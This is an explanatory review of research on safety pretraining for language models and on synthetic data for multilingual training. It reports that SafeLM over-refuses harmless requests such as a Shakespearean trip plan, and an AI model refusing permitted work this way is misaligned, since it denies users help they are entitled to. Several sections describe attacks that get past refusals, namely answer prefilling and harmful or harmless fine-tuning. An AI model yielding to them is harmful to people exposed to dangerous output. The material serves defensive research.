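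SafeBeam, a modified version of beam search, uses this estimate while the model generates text. At each step, it estimates how likely the warning token would be after each candidate continuation, discards the half where the token is most likely, and keeps the most fluent of the rest. If the token's probabilities after four candidates are 0.30, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam discards the first two, even if they are the most fluent. It also discards half the candidates on harmless prompts, where the differences in probability may mean nothing.

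### How much of the improvement comes from the synthetic text?

Maini and colleagues trained models on progressively richer data mixtures, then gave each model the same kind of instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After tuning, all the models rarely complied with such requests, and they differed little from one another.

The differences appeared after one more round of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. This nearly quadrupled the ASR of the model with standard pretraining. The ablation, which added one ingredient at a time, measures ASR after this mathematics training, so it mainly tests how well safety training survives later training. It is weaker evidence of how safe a model is on release.

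| Pretraining text | ASR after mathematics training | Change from the row above, in points | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 | not given |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 | 42.9% |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | −11.6 | not given |

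The headline result, which Maini and colleagues repeat in the version published at NeurIPS, is a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Synthetic text lowered the rate to 20.0%, which is 18.8 of the 30.4 points, and the tags and the decoding method that uses them account for the rest. A developer who uses the rewritten data with ordinary decoding should expect a rate closer to 20% than to 8%.

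The tags also have to be used from pretraining onward. When the researchers introduced them only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 30%.

The paper describes moral education as bringing the largest gain, but its figures show that it brought the smallest gain of the three kinds of synthetic text. The attack success rate (ASR) was lowest after moral education was added because the other two kinds had already been added. The order matters for the other steps too, since refusal dialogues might have lowered the ASR more if they had been added before the rewritten text.

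Maini and colleagues also suggest that the articles help the model "internalize principles". The experiment can't show this, because the articles come from the refusal dialogues and may help simply by presenting the same refusals in another format. A control with an equal amount of extra refusal dialogue would separate the two explanations.

Models trained on the mixture with rewritten text did almost as well on ability tests as models trained on raw text. So did models trained only on the safest text, although the usual objection to removing harmful text is that it discards knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, models scored 35.2% when trained on raw text, 34.6% on the safest text, and 33.0% on the mixture with rewritten text. These gaps are small, but they give no sign that rewriting preserved facts that removal lost, so the case for rewriting in this experiment depends on its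 safety results.

### Why can removing harmful text backfire?

The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is surprising because the model trained only on the safest text had the fewest harmful examples to imitate. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no exposure to unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues (2025), who deliberately added toxic text to pretraining, give a more detailed explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

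They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, with two training runs for each mixture. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from the direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table gives Perspective API toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts.

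| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan text | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan text | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan text | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
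| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With any of the treatments, the model trained on 4chan text ended up less toxic than the model trained without it. The benefit of steering peaked when the share of 4chan text was about 10% and shrank with larger shares. The best share may well differ for other models.

Kenneth Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. For a concept $i$ with a direction $v_i$ of length 1, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

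$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert$$

Steering away from toxicity with strength $\alpha$ adds $-\alpha v_{\text{tox}}$ to the activations. This changes the strength of concept $j$ in the activations by $-\alpha\,(v_{\text{tox}}\cdot v_j)$. If the overlap $v_{\text{tox}}\cdot v_j$ is 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of the other concept, which might be useful. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large.

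Some overlap is unavoidable. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, the highest entanglement of any concept is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, this gives 0.43. The concepts with very little training data became the most entangled, but as the researchers added data, their entanglement fell toward the average of the others. By analogy, a model that rarely trains on abuse would not form a clear concept of it, so developers would have trouble suppressing abuse without damaging something else.

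The language models provide some direct evidence for this. Probes detected toxic text slightly better in the model whose training data included 25% 4chan text. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, but more of the model's components became very good detectors, and steering uses only the best ones.

The benefit of the 4chan text depended on the detoxification method. Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind targeted sampling, gained only about 2 points from it, while DPO on RealToxicityPrompts gained nearly 17. A plausible reason is that DPO and steering both push a model away from something, which is easier when the model has a clear concept of what to avoid. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger in the model trained with 4chan text. Medium steering with 4chan text did about as much damage as strong steering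 without it. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

The evidence on misuse is even weaker. With strong steering, automatically optimised attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean model. The 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance.

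### When removal works

Removal has worked well for at least one kind of content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 10% of documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about this material but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. They could still use such information when the prompt included it.

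The difference probably depends on what a model can infer from the remaining text. Specialised laboratory knowledge is hard to reconstruct, so a model can't easily supply it without having trained on it. Insults and threats require no special knowledge, and any model that writes fluent English has most of what it needs to produce them. Removing text therefore makes more sense for rare facts than for ways of behaving.

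### When should the rewritten text come in?

SafeLM trained on rewritten text from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, January 2026), most of the same group tested whether that is the best time to start. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only and adding the rewritten text, refusals and other interventions after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of training. In the 100% case, the model never trained on the interventions, which is the same as only removing the harmful text.

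The best starting point depended on how the models generated text:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under automatically optimised attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary decoding, the model with no interventions was the least safe after pretraining. This agrees with the earlier result for the safest text alone but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two studies share data, methods and researchers.

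SafeBeam relies on accurate probabilities for the warning token, and a model trained on tagged text from the beginning has more practice predicting it. A probe inside the models supports this explanation, since it separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly when tagging started earlier.

Sam and colleagues offer an untested hypothesis for the results with ordinary decoding. A model may need to learn general language and facts first, so that the safety material can build on stable knowledge. If the material comes too early, the model may learn shallow rules that later training easily erases. This doesn't explain why a delayed start helped SafeBeam against optimised attacks, a result they describe as surprising.

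An earlier start also means more synthetic text in total. The interventions cover all 600 billion tokens of training when they start at 0%, the last 480 billion when they start at 20%, and the last 240 billion when they start at 60%. Under ordinary decoding, the earliest start didn't give the best results, which suggests that quantity isn't all that matters. But the error ranges on the safety results seem to reflect repeated sampling from the same models, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would differ.

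A developer who controls how a model runs could use SafeBeam and start immediately. A developer who publishes the model's parameters can't make anyone use SafeBeam, so starting at around 20% seems better in that case.

The effect on knowledge is unclear. In this study, the TriviaQA score was 12.7% with a start at 0% and 6.0% with safe text only, which suggests that the rewritten text contained useful facts. In the original ablation, rewriting gave no such benefit, and all the scores were above 30%. The evaluation or training set-ups must have differed in some important way, so neither result is strong evidence.

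### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Rewriting and removing harmful text both aim to produce safe training text. In *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026), Jinhan Li, Kexian Tang and colleagues argue that even perfectly safe text would not be enough to make a model safe, because the model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer.

Testing this on web text is hard because nobody knows exactly what a model has trained on. So the researchers built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. A statement can run forward, from a drug to its effect, or in reverse, from an effect to a drug that causes it, and the effect can be good or bad. Of these four combinations, only naming a drug that will cause a given bad effect counts as harmful. Stating that a drug has a bad side effect is allowed, since patients need to know that.

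The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this world, then taught them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused direct requests. The researchers then tried to get around the refusals, either by supplying the first word of the answer and letting the model continue or by fine-tuning the model on harmless questions. An attack succeeded if the model named a correct drug.

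| Pretraining text | ASR when the attacker supplies the first word | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mentions of bad effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Harmful statements removed, safety judgements inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removal failed because the harmful answers follow from the permitted statements. A model that has learned that drug B causes heart failure can sometimes answer the reverse question, which drug causes heart failure, even if it never saw the fact stated that way in training. Removing every mention of bad effects prevented this but lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Much of that drop may be unavoidable in this design, because one of the three kinds of permitted questions is about bad effects.

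Rewriting did worse than removal. The rewritten statements call the bad effect dangerous, but they still connect it to the drug, which is what an attacker wants to know. The same could happen with real text if, for example, a recontextualised page about a poison kept all the facts, including the dangerous ones.

This test is harsher than the one used for SafeLM. The rewriting in MedSafetyWorld follows a fixed template and lacks the original method's varied formats, refusal dialogues and moral education. The artificial world also consists entirely of facts that are dangerous in one direction, while much of the harmful text on the web is abuse or prejudice that contains no useful information. The result is a good reason not to rely on rewriting for dangerous knowledge, but much weaker evidence against rewriting hateful text.

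The experiment also helps reconcile the earlier findings on removal. O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge that was hard to derive from the remaining text, and the model did not recover it. In MedSafetyWorld, the missing statements could be derived in one short step from those that remained.

### Inserting safety judgements

The fourth row of the table shows the alternative that Jinhan Li and colleagues propose, Safety Reflection Pretraining. It leaves the wording of the pretraining text alone and adds short judgements to it:

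1. A program splits each document into segments of up to about 100 words, without breaking sentences where possible.
2. A small safety classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, names the type of harm.
3. The program inserts this label after the segment.
4. After an unsafe label, it also inserts the token that ends a text.

The model therefore learns to judge its own text at regular intervals and to stop if it judges the text bad. The fine-tuning examples contain the same kind of labels, so the model also does this in conversations.

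SafeLM's tags look similar, but they appear at random positions, sometimes before the harmful words they refer to. This means they can't be used to judge what the model has just written, so SafeLM depends on SafeBeam, while the new method works with ordinary decoding.

The researchers tested it on models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of real web text. When an attacker supplied the first few characters of a harmful answer, the unprotected model complied 64% of the time. Adding judgements to both pretraining and fine-tuning reduced this to 7%. Adding them to fine-tuning alone reduced it to 18%, so most of the protection against this attack doesn't require changing pretraining. Adding them to pretraining alone had no effect (65%).

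Learning the habit during pretraining matters more when a model is later fine-tuned on deliberately harmful examples, which quickly erased the habit from models that had learned it only during fine-tuning. In this test, SafeLM's attack success rate rose above 75%, and it stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam. The resistance to later training that Maini and colleagues found with mathematics problems doesn't extend to deliberate attempts to remove the habit.

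But these tests of the new method assume that the company running the model mixes about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and starts each answer with the token that opens a judgement. Without those two measures, the attack success rate (ASR) was 21% instead of 0% after harmless fine-tuning, and 80% instead of 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can leave out both measures, so the problem remains unsolved for openly released models.

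Nobody seems to have combined inserted judgements with recontextualised text. The two methods change different things, and neither design prevents a developer from using both.

### Does rewritten text make a model refuse more?

Jinhan Li and colleagues also report that SafeLM refuses too many harmless requests. It declined to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because the style was inappropriate, and it declined to write an advertisement for diapers. On 300 everyday instructions, a judge model rated 88.7% of its answers helpful, compared with 93.7% for their baseline and 96.0% for their own model. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, SafeLM scored 13% and the baseline 27%.

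Maini and colleagues had found no such problem. They used 300 harmless prompts that sound harmful, which should be a harder test, and the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as one with standard pretraining. However, in their introduction they concede "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", which fits poorly with that result.

Maini and colleagues gave both of their models the same instruction tuning, so their comparison isolates the effect of the pretraining text. Jinhan Li and colleagues compared the finished SafeLM with models tuned on a different collection of instructions. SafeLM had also trained on six times as much pretraining text, and it won more head-to-head comparisons of answer quality (38%, against 23% and 22% for the other two models). Li's figures fairly describe SafeLM as released, but we can't tell from them whether the pretraining or the instruction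 tuning made it refuse.

The timing study comes closest to settling this. It used the same type of everyday instructions as Jinhan Li and colleagues and kept the instruction tuning the same for every model. Under ordinary decoding, models that began training on rewritten text and refusals earlier complied with harmless requests slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often but gave better answers when they complied. The rewritten text is therefore unlikely to have caused SafeLM's refusals, and SafeLM's instruction tuning is a more likely cause.

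## How does synthetic data help a model cover more languages?

Almost all the experiments described so far used English text. In most other languages, developers have a more basic problem than toxicity. Few example prompts and answers exist for fine-tuning, and people write new ones slowly. A common solution is to have a stronger model write them. Developers often choose the largest model they can get as the teacher, but a model excellent in English may be a poor teacher for Arabic.

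*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared ten teacher models in six languages. Each teacher produced 10,500 prompt–answer pairs per language, in three separate runs, and the researchers fine-tuned a small open student model, OLMo 3 7B, on each set. Their score combines the quality of the data (variety, fluency and a judge model's rating) with the student's improvement on tests of cultural knowledge, chat and mathematics. A score of zero means an average teacher. The table shows five of the ten.

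| Teacher | Arabic | Czech | German | Spanish | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.66 | 1.36 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.06 | 0.22 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| Command A | −1.36 | 0.11 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.12 | 0.02 | 1.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.96 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.18 | −0.37 |

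Four teachers each ranked first in at least one language, although the top scores in German were nearly tied. Command A was the best teacher in Japanese but the second worst of the ten in Arabic. Size was a poor predictor of teaching performance. Llama 3.1 70B came ninth overall, behind a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters.

The student also copies its teacher's mistakes, including mistakes in the language itself. In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case from building a dataset for 13 Indian languages. When they asked for translations into Assamese, the teacher often wrote Bengali, a related language that shares its script. A language-identification program removed these answers, which would have taught a student to reply in the wrong language.

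### Choosing a teacher for each prompt

If different teacher models are good at different languages, a developer can use several and choose which one answers each prompt, which is called routing. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of routing.

In fixed routing, the developer assigns one teacher to each language in advance. This needs only one answer per prompt, but the developer has to know which teacher is best, and public rankings may not help. One teacher in the study was a Turkish specialist that topped a Turkish leaderboard, yet when a reward model chose among the teachers' answers, it picked the specialist's for only 0.6% of Turkish prompts.

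Reward-based routing is a form of targeted sampling in which each teacher generates one candidate answer and a reward model scores the candidates. It requires no prior knowledge of the teachers, but the developer has to generate many answers that are then discarded.

Learned routing tries to avoid that expense. A small model, the router, reads only the prompt and predicts which teacher would score best, and only that teacher writes an answer. To train the router, the researchers had the teachers answer a separate set of prompts and scored the results. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of the teachers' scores on prompt $p$, and $R(p)$ is the router's list of probabilities, the training loss is

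$$\mathcal{L}(p,\mathbf{r})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(R(p)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{r})\big),\qquad \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{r})_j=\frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_m e^{r_m}}$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss is zero when the router's probabilities match them.

Here is an example with three teachers, two languages and invented scores.

| Prompt | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C |
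|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| French 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Turkish 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Turkish 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

B is the best single teacher, with an average of 2.13, compared with 1.88 for picking teachers at random. Fixed routing sends French to B and Turkish to C, which raises the average to 2.75. Reward-based routing reaches 3.0 because it also uses A's better answer to the first French prompt, but it needs twelve answers instead of four.

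For that first French prompt, the softmax of the scores is about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), which is the router's target. A router that predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a loss of 0.08, and training moves its prediction closer to the target. If the router learns only that B is good at French and C at Turkish, it does exactly as well as fixed routing. To do better, it has to predict from the prompt alone that A will answer this prompt well.

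### What routing gained

The study used nine teachers with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Three were general models (Aya 23, Llama 3 and Gemma 2), four specialised in groups of related languages, and two specialised in Chinese and Turkish. The researchers translated 10,000 English prompts into six other languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian) and fine-tuned the student, Aya 23 8B, on one answer to each of the 70,000 prompts.

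GPT-4 then compared pairs of students on 200 open-ended prompts per language. Routing used a different model as the reward model, so no single model both selected the data and judged the results. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the student trained on routed data won, then the percentage it lost. The rest were ties.

| Routing method | Against random routing | Against Aya 23 alone | Against Llama 3 alone | Against Gemma 2 alone |
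|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 52.7 / 29.8 | 53.6 / 35.0 | 53.5 / 37.9 | 47.9 / 42.2 |
| Reward-based | 56.2 / 25.6 | 57.9 / 31.6 | 55.3 / 33.8 | 49.3 / 38.5 |
| Learned | 46.4 / 33.0 | 50.9 / 35.0 | 50.9 / 41.1 | 45.0 / 43.6 |

The abstract of the 2024 version of *Multilingual Arbitration* reports gains of "up to 56.5%" over the best single teacher, but the body gives 28.1% for that comparison, and the win rates support the body. Both figures are relative gains, calculated as wins minus losses, divided by losses. Against Gemma 2, the strongest single teacher, reward-based routing's win rate was 10.8 points higher than its loss rate of 38.5%, a relative gain of 28.1%. The 56.5% matches, apart from rounding, the average over all three single teachers, against which routing won 54.2% and lost 34.6%. The published version (Odumakinde, D’souza and colleagues, 2025) drops the incorrect sentence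 from its abstract.

Each cell is based on 1,400 comparisons, so the gap between wins and losses has a standard error of at least 2.5 points. The error is probably somewhat larger because the seven languages share the same prompts. The 10.8-point lead over Gemma 2 is still hard to explain by chance, but chance could easily explain learned routing's 1.4-point lead.

Using several teachers did not by itself improve the student. In a separate comparison, a student trained only on Llama 3's answers slightly outperformed one trained on answers from a randomly chosen teacher for each prompt (47.2% to 42.8%). Training on every teacher's answer to each prompt also did worse than training on only the best answer in all seven languages, even though it provided several times as much data.

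The gain may be overstated. The language-group specialists had trained partly on answers from the much larger Command R+, so the pool contained knowledge that the single teachers may have lacked. On three multiple-choice tests, the student with reward-based routing averaged 59.5%, while the student taught only by Gemma 2 averaged 59.3%. Routing also made answers longer, and model judges often favor longer answers. Length can't be the main explanation, though, because learned routing produced by far the longest answers and won least often.

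Learned routing saves fewer answers than the paper suggests. Odumakinde and colleagues call it nine times more efficient than reward-based routing because it needs one answer per prompt instead of nine. But they list only three to five available teachers for each language, so reward-based routing needed about 290,000 answers in total, roughly four times as many as learned routing. To train the router, the available teachers also had to answer another 60,419 prompts, which adds about 250,000 answers if those prompts were spread evenly over the languages. By this estimate, learned routing saves nothing until a developer has around 80,000 prompts, so it makes more sense for very large datasets.

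A larger run with 23 languages and about 1.36 million prompts used teachers of up to 123 billion parameters. The resulting 8-billion-parameter student beat Google's chat version of Gemma 2 9B in 19 of the languages. In English, it lost 57% of comparisons and won 37%.

### Did the least-resourced languages gain most?

Both abstracts say so. The 2024 version refers to the least-resourced languages in its pool, and the 2025 version simply to "low-resource languages". But none of the seven languages is low-resource. The study's own classification puts five of them in the high-resource group and two, Turkish and Ukrainian, in the middle. These are the relative gains from reward-based routing:

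| Language | Resource level | Gain over single teachers | Gain over random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | High | 114.5% | 101.8% |
| Arabic | High | 75.7% | 115.1% |
| Ukrainian | Middle | 59.9% | 172.9% |
| English | High | 55.2% | 116.0% |
| Turkish | Middle | 52.2% | 228.9% |
| German | High | 31.7% | 76.7% |
| French | High | 22.5% | 79.3% |

The comparison with single teachers gives little support to the claim that the middle group of languages gains more than the high-resource group. The claim relies on grouped results, which show gains of 56.1% for the middle group and 35.7% for the high-resource group. Those two numbers imply an overall gain of about 41%, but the reported overall gain is 56.5%. The gains for individual languages average 59%, which is much closer to the reported figure, and they put the high-resource group slightly ahead. The two largest gains are also in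 high-resource languages.

Turkish and Ukrainian gained the most over random routing, likely because fewer of the teachers were good at those languages, so choosing a teacher at random did more harm. This result is useful for a developer with a mixed pool of teachers, but it doesn't show whether routing helps with languages in which every teacher is poor.

### Translate, write directly, or adapt the prompts?

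The developer also has to decide how the teacher produces the text. The simplest way is to generate answers in English and translate them. Odumakinde and colleagues compared this with having the same teacher, Llama 3, answer directly in the target language. The student trained on direct answers won 55.7% of comparisons and lost 37.4%. The student trained on translated answers even lost to the one trained with random routing.

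This result partly reflects the translator used, a 3.3-billion-parameter model from 2022. Chitale and colleagues warn that this model and others that translate sentence by sentence can lose context and introduce subtle errors. The prompts in both arms were also machine-translated, so the experiment is evidence against translating answers, not prompts.

With better translation, the method does well in major European languages. For *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) translated English datasets into German, Spanish, French and Italian with recent open models, and had linguists revise the instructions until reviewers were satisfied. Raters with university-level knowledge of the language approved at least 84% of the sampled entries in every translated dataset and language, except for Spanish questions about tables (76%). Approval was lowest for a dataset that a model wrote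 from scratch, with explicit constraints in each instruction. Only 72% of its Italian entries passed, because some answers broke the constraints and some instructions lacked necessary context. Baiamonte and colleagues report that student models trained on the multilingual collection did better outside English than those trained on the English originals.

Translation also keeps the content of the original, which may be of little use to speakers of another language. Some developers therefore have the teacher write directly in the target language. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project on pretraining text for Indian languages, instructs the teacher to write as an Indian person described in the prompt, to use examples from Indian life, and not to translate. Chitale and colleagues gave the teacher local facts by using Wikipedia pages in each language as source material.

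Their dataset, Updesh, combines both approaches. One part is reasoning and mathematics problems translated from English, and the other is tasks generated from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-4 on each part and on both together, then measured the quality of its translations and summaries on a scale of 0 to 100. The model scored 28.6 before training, 32.0 with the Wikipedia part, 1.8 with the translated part and 32.7 with both. They conclude that their approach is better than "naive translation".

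The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the two parts teach different tasks. The Wikipedia part includes practice in translating and summarising, which the test measured, while the translated part consists mostly of puzzles and problems. A fair comparison would need both parts to teach the same tasks. On practical questions from Indian users, the difference was much smaller. The model trained on the Wikipedia part won 52% of its comparisons with other models, and the one trained on the translated part won 46%. Two versions trained on both parts won 62% and 71%.

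Miranda and colleagues kept the tasks more comparable. They had three of their teachers invent new prompts, answer existing ones, or answer prompts translated from English, always writing the answers in the target language. In German, inventing prompts worked best for all three teachers. In Arabic and Indonesian, existing or translated prompts did at least as well for every teacher, though the better of the two varied. This may be because teachers can invent good prompts only in languages they know very well.

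A third approach edits the translated prompts before the teacher answers them. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Art of Asking* for 12 languages spoken in Europe, with up to 10,000 prompts in each. When a prompt about Thanksgiving dishes is translated into German, their first edit makes the wording natural and replaces Thanksgiving with *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, and the teacher then lists German dishes. A cultural edit changes the question to one about Christmas in Germany. A difficulty edit makes the task more demanding, for example by adding a request for a shopping list for the side dishes.

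Gemma 3 27B both made the edits and wrote the answers. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model whose pretraining officially covered only five of the 12 languages.

| Prompts | Knowledge test | School mathematics | Wins against plain translation, difficult questions | Wins against plain translation, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 52.5% | 56.2% | | |
| Natural wording | 53.1% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 63.8% |
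| Cultural edit | 57.9% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Difficulty edit | 54.5% | 65.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Half cultural, half difficulty | 57.2% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 66.9% |

Making the prompts' wording more natural barely changed the test scores on its own, so awkward translation was not their main problem. Changing what the prompts asked helped much more. The difficulty edit more than doubled the length of the teacher's answers, which gave the student more text to train on and may explain part of the gain. The cultural edit made the answers slightly shorter, so length can't explain its gain. On the knowledge test, it raised scores more on questions that depend on culture (7 points) than on others (2 points), as expected. But local references can hardly explain a gain of almost 10 points in mathematics, and the paper doesn't explain it.

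Human raters also preferred the mixed version to plain translation in creative writing. Mora and colleagues could run this human evaluation in only two languages, both high-resource. For the other languages, the preferences come from GPT-4.1, and the open-ended test questions were translated. They point out that judge models may have learned to score translated-sounding text higher, which would make the measured gains smaller than the real ones.

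### Languages without a competent teacher or judge

Chitale and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 2,400 languages, with 1.2 billion speakers, have almost no presence online. All the methods above need a model that already writes the language reasonably well. Mora and colleagues say their method can't work from a "cold start", and Odumakinde and colleagues say routing is "currently infeasible" for extremely low-resource languages because no suitable teachers exist for them.

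Problems appear well before that point. Welsh, Basque and Latvian had the fewest resources of the languages Mora and colleagues tested, and the team's translation model was much weaker in all three. In Basque and Welsh, student models trained on data edited for natural wording were worse at mathematics than those trained on plain translations. The mixed version led to better creative writing than the natural-wording edit in Welsh and Latvian, but not in Basque.

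The reward model that judges the teachers' outputs can also fail. If it can't distinguish good Basque from bad, reward-based routing amounts to random routing with extra computation, and random routing did no better than a single decent teacher. To test how far a model can replace native speakers as a judge, Chitale and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people rate 2,000 items in five Indian languages. GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on 96% to 98% of judgements about toxicity, but on only 45% to 60% of those about fluency and whether a speaker stayed in character.

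The human raters gave the lowest of three scores in only 27 of about 10,000 ratings, and mostly gave the highest. Their disagreement with GPT-4o therefore probably means that it marked down text that native speakers found fluent. A developer who filtered by its scores would throw away good data. But because nearly all the human ratings are at the top of a three-point scale, they can't be used to separate excellent text from acceptable text.

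DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, considered human rating the only feasible check for African languages. They had several commercial models write short sentences in ten languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Wolof and Dholuo. Native-speaking linguists rated the naturalness of about 1,200 sentences per language on a scale of 1 to 7. For each language, the researchers then used the model with the highest average rating, which amounts to fixed routing with people in place of a reward model. In eight of the ten languages, the average rating was above 5, the level they considered good enough for their purpose.

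That purpose was to turn the sentences into artificial speech and train speech recognition on it. In Hausa, 250 hours of real speech plus 250 hours of synthetic speech worked as well as 500 hours of real speech. In Dholuo, the results depended on the test. The sentences were only 5 to 15 words long, so the ratings don't show that these models could write the long, accurate answers needed to train a chat model. The researchers also chose the languages partly based on whether they could find enough linguists to rate the text. For most of Africa's more than 2,300 languages, a developer would have to find and pay such raters before knowing whether any model can write usable sentences.

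## Does safety training hold across languages?

Most safety data is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Developers who use such data rely on transfer, meaning that training in one language also changes how a model behaves in others. How well this works depends partly on whether the training targets toxic wording or harmful requests.

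### Toxicity training in English

Training a model to avoid toxic wording in one language can transfer strongly to others. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Both continuations are synthetic. Lee and colleagues had generated them with GPT-2 for an earlier study, running the model once normally and once with a toxicity probe used to steer it toward abuse.

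The researchers tested the models in 17 languages. Some prompts were professionally translated from RealToxicityPrompts, and others targeted toxicity specific to one culture. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and Perspective API scored them. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | EMT, before → after | Toxicity probability, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
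|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 0.50 → 0.16 | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 0.52 → 0.27 | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.61 → 0.30 | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Aya 23, 8B | 0.56 → 0.30 | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 |

Toxicity probability fell by more than half in all six models. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only a LoRA-style add-on for them but trained all the parameters of the smaller ones. Perplexity rose, which means the continuations became somewhat less fluent.

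To find out why English data had this effect, the researchers looked inside mGPT. Each layer of the model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds the following to the model's internal representation $x$ of the text:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_j \sigma(k_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

Each term in the sum is one neuron. The vector $k_j$ acts as a detector, because its product with $x$ is large when the text has a certain pattern. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to about zero. The vector $v_j$ makes certain words more likely. If the detector returns 2, the block adds $2v_j$. If training lowers the detector's value to 0.1, those words get almost no boost.

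The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxicity in English comments, then picked the 100 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons whose vectors $v_j$ were most similar to it. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts, and they also responded to toxic prompts in many of the other languages. Several of the 36 each promote words on a single theme, such as sex or corruption, in many languages.

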